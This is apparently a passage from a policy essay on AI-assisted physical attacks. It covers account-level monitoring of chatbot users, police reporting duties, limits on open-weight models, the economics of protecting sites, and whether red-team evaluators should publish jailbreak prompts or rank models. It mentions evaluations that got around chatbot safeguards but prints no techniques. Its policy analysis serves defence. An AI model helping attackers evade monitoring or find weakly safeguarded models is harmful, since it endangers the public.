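Some attack planning is obvious from a month of questions but looks innocent in any single one. A model that handles each question separately will miss it, but monitoring whole accounts can catch it. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it uses "monitoring, human review and enforcement". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day GAO released its findings, also describes monitoring as one of several layers of defence.

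Monitoring suits physical attacks fairly well because a warning can still be useful after the chat ends. The objections are about privacy and false alarms. Attack planning is so rare that any filter for it will flag mostly harmless people, as the arithmetic on police referrals showed, and the police could end up questioning a novelist or a security consultant about their research.

Hassan's proposal to report "illegal activity" would need careful drafting. Asking how a site is protected is usually legal, so a duty to report only illegal activity would miss most early planning. A duty to report anything suspicious would encourage companies to report too much to protect themselves, leaving police less time for serious cases. A duty to report only credible plans to hurt people seems better, with published figures on how many reports led to an arrest or a discovered plot.

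Monitoring also costs money. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, but that monitoring is part of the company's response to cyber risks. Monitoring ordinary chats for signs of violence could cost much more or much less.

### Limits on open-weight models

Stricter monitoring gives attackers a reason to switch to a model they can run themselves. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to prefer open-weight models if these keep up with closed ones, and warn that developers would then see less of what attackers do. A government could require developers to test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, or forbid the release of the most capable ones. It could also pressure websites that host versions altered to comply with any request.

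The main argument against limits is that people would use other countries' models instead. A speaker at a House hearing reported by Tech Policy Press said the United States needs capable open-weight models of its own, so that companies and governments have an alternative to foreign ones. Limits would also not affect models that people have already downloaded.

Whether a limit would reduce the risk of physical attacks depends on how much more the next model helps attackers than existing models do. If it raises an attacker's chance of success by only one percentage point, forbidding it prevents very little harm and deprives many legitimate users of a useful tool. The case for forbidding it is much stronger if the increase is ten points. Testing the new model without its safeguards alongside the best existing open-weight model would help estimate the increase, and should be done before release.

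### Stronger protection of sites

Better protection works whether an attacker uses a chatbot, a library or an accomplice, so it is useful even if models provide no uplift. In the worked example, doubling the attempts raised the expected loss from $0.2 million to $0.4 million a year. Raising P_E from 0.9 to 0.95 would bring it back to $0.2 million, so the owner could justify spending up to $200,000 a year on that improvement.

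But there are many sites. If the same attempts are spread over 1,000 similar sites and nobody knows which one an attacker will choose, the same improvement is worth only $200 a year at each site, which won't pay for much more than a better padlock. This is the strongest economic argument for safeguards on the models, since a safeguard that works protects all 1,000 sites. It is also a reason to reduce C, for example by keeping spare equipment and planning for quick repairs. Several sites can share a stock of spares, which are also useful after a storm.

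Homeland Security Newswire describes chatbots' safeguards as the first of several defences against an attack and says that most of the others are unfinished. If so, safeguarding chatbots and protecting sites are complementary. But before spending money on sites, a government would need to know which ones carry the most risk, and it could not have learned this from the sector assessments that GAO reviewed.

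### How much evaluators should publish

An evaluator who finds a way to get dangerous help from a model has to decide what to tell the public. FedScoop reports that GAO withheld its prompts and what Kevin Walsh called the "recipes" for the attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda released all of their prompts. They argued that developers and researchers had already documented similar uses, and that publication lets others reproduce the results and build defences.

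Both decisions are defensible because the material differed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's prompts were ordinary technical questions, each about one small task, and many had legitimate uses. GAO had complete plans for attacks that could kill people, and it had found ways around the safeguards of products that anyone could use at the time.

Whether and when to publish a weakness also depends on how quickly defenders can fix it. A developer may be able to block a prompt within days, so an evaluator can warn the company privately and publish once the fix is in place. That doesn't work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The owner of a vulnerable site may need years to rebuild it, which is a strong reason never to publish what a model revealed about a real place.

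Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anthropic said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, and outside researchers can't check a result if they know neither the prompts nor the answers. Lawmakers may then rely on a headline. Organisations can also use safety as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. Anthropic's policy has rules for redacting its published risk reports and for external review. An outside reviewer who sees the full text could judge whether each redaction is really for safety.

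Evaluators can publish most of what readers need without helping an attacker, including the number of attempts, the testers' experience, the hours they spent, the grading rules and how much the experts disagreed. They can also publish the share of each plan that came from the model, as long as the plan itself stays private. They can share prompts and answers with the developer and a few vetted researchers, but should share details of a site only with its owner. Keeping the prompts private also prevents developers from training their models to pass the test.

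Deciding whether to name the models is harder. GAO kept its results anonymous, which avoids directing attackers to the most helpful platform but also prevents customers and lawmakers from holding the right company to account. Tech Against Terrorism published a ranking, which puts pressure on the worst performers but also helps attackers identify them. An evaluator could give companies a fixed period to improve, test again, and then publish the names with both results. This works for hosted chatbots, but waiting achieves little for an open-weight model with weak safeguards. Determined users can find such a model without a ranking, so the evaluator may as well name it at once.
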